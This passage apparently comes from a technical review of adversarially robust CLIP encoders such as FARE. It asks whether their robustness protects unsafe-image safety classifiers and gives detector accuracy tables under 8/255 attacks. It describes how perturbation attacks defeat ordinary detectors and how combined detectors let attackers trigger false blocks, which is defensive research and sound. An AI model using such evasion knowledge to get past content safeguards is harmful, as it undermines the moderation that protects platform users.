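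In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), an encoder fine-tuned on attacked web images and their captions still lost accuracy under attack. Averaged over 14 datasets, it reached 56.07% on clean images and 33.62% under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) follows the same plan as FARE, fine-tuning the encoder once and swapping it directly into LLaVA.

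### Whether the protection reaches a safety classifier

Croce and colleagues built a detector for unsafe images on a FARE encoder. It copies the label of the most similar image in a small labeled collection, with no trained classifier on top of the encoder. They compared it with the same detector built on ordinary CLIP and with the LAION detector. The attacker had access to the encoder but not to the labeled collection or the LAION classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

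| Detector | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Most similar image, ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Most similar image, FARE | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION and FARE combined | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The encoder's robustness clearly carries over to the detector, even at twice the perturbation budget used to train the encoder. But the detector wrongly flagged 7.8% of safe images, compared with 4.6% using ordinary CLIP, so the robust encoder added about 3 percentage points. The LAION detector flagged only 1.8%, but it had far more labeled data, which makes ordinary CLIP the fairer comparison. On a platform where nearly all images are safe, an extra 3 points would still mean many more posts for people to review.

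Combining the two detectors caught 91.0% of attacked unsafe images but let through only 9.3% of attacked safe ones. Judging by the figures, the combination appears to flag an image if either detector does, which makes false alarms easy to cause. This is tolerable in a dataset filter, where losing some harmless pictures does little damage, but not on a social network if anyone can get harmless posts blocked.

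An attacker who also knew the labeled collection would probably do better against the FARE detector than these figures show. Robustness also depends on the kind of perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training of CLIP did not make it robust to universal patterns with an L₂ limit or to visible patches.

None of these studies put a robust encoder into a guard model. Swapping one in is simplest when the original encoder has stayed frozen, as in LLaVA. If developers have fine-tuned the encoder along with the language model, the original CLIP vectors are no longer the right reference. In that case, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest running FARE on the finished model, with its own encoder as the reference. This would need no labels and little extra computation.
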